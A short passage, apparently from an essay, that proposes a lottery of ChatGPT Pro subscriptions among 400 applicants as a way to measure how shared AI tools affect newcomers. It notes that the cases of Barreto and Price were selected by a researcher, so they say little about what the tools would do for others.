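A lottery could provide much of the evidence on how shared tools affect newcomers. Barreto and Price got their ChatGPT Pro subscriptions because an AI researcher had noticed them, so we can learn little from their success about what the subscriptions would do for anyone else. A funder could give subscriptions to 200 applicants chosen at random from 400, then compare the two groups' solved problems, published work and skill without AI two years later.
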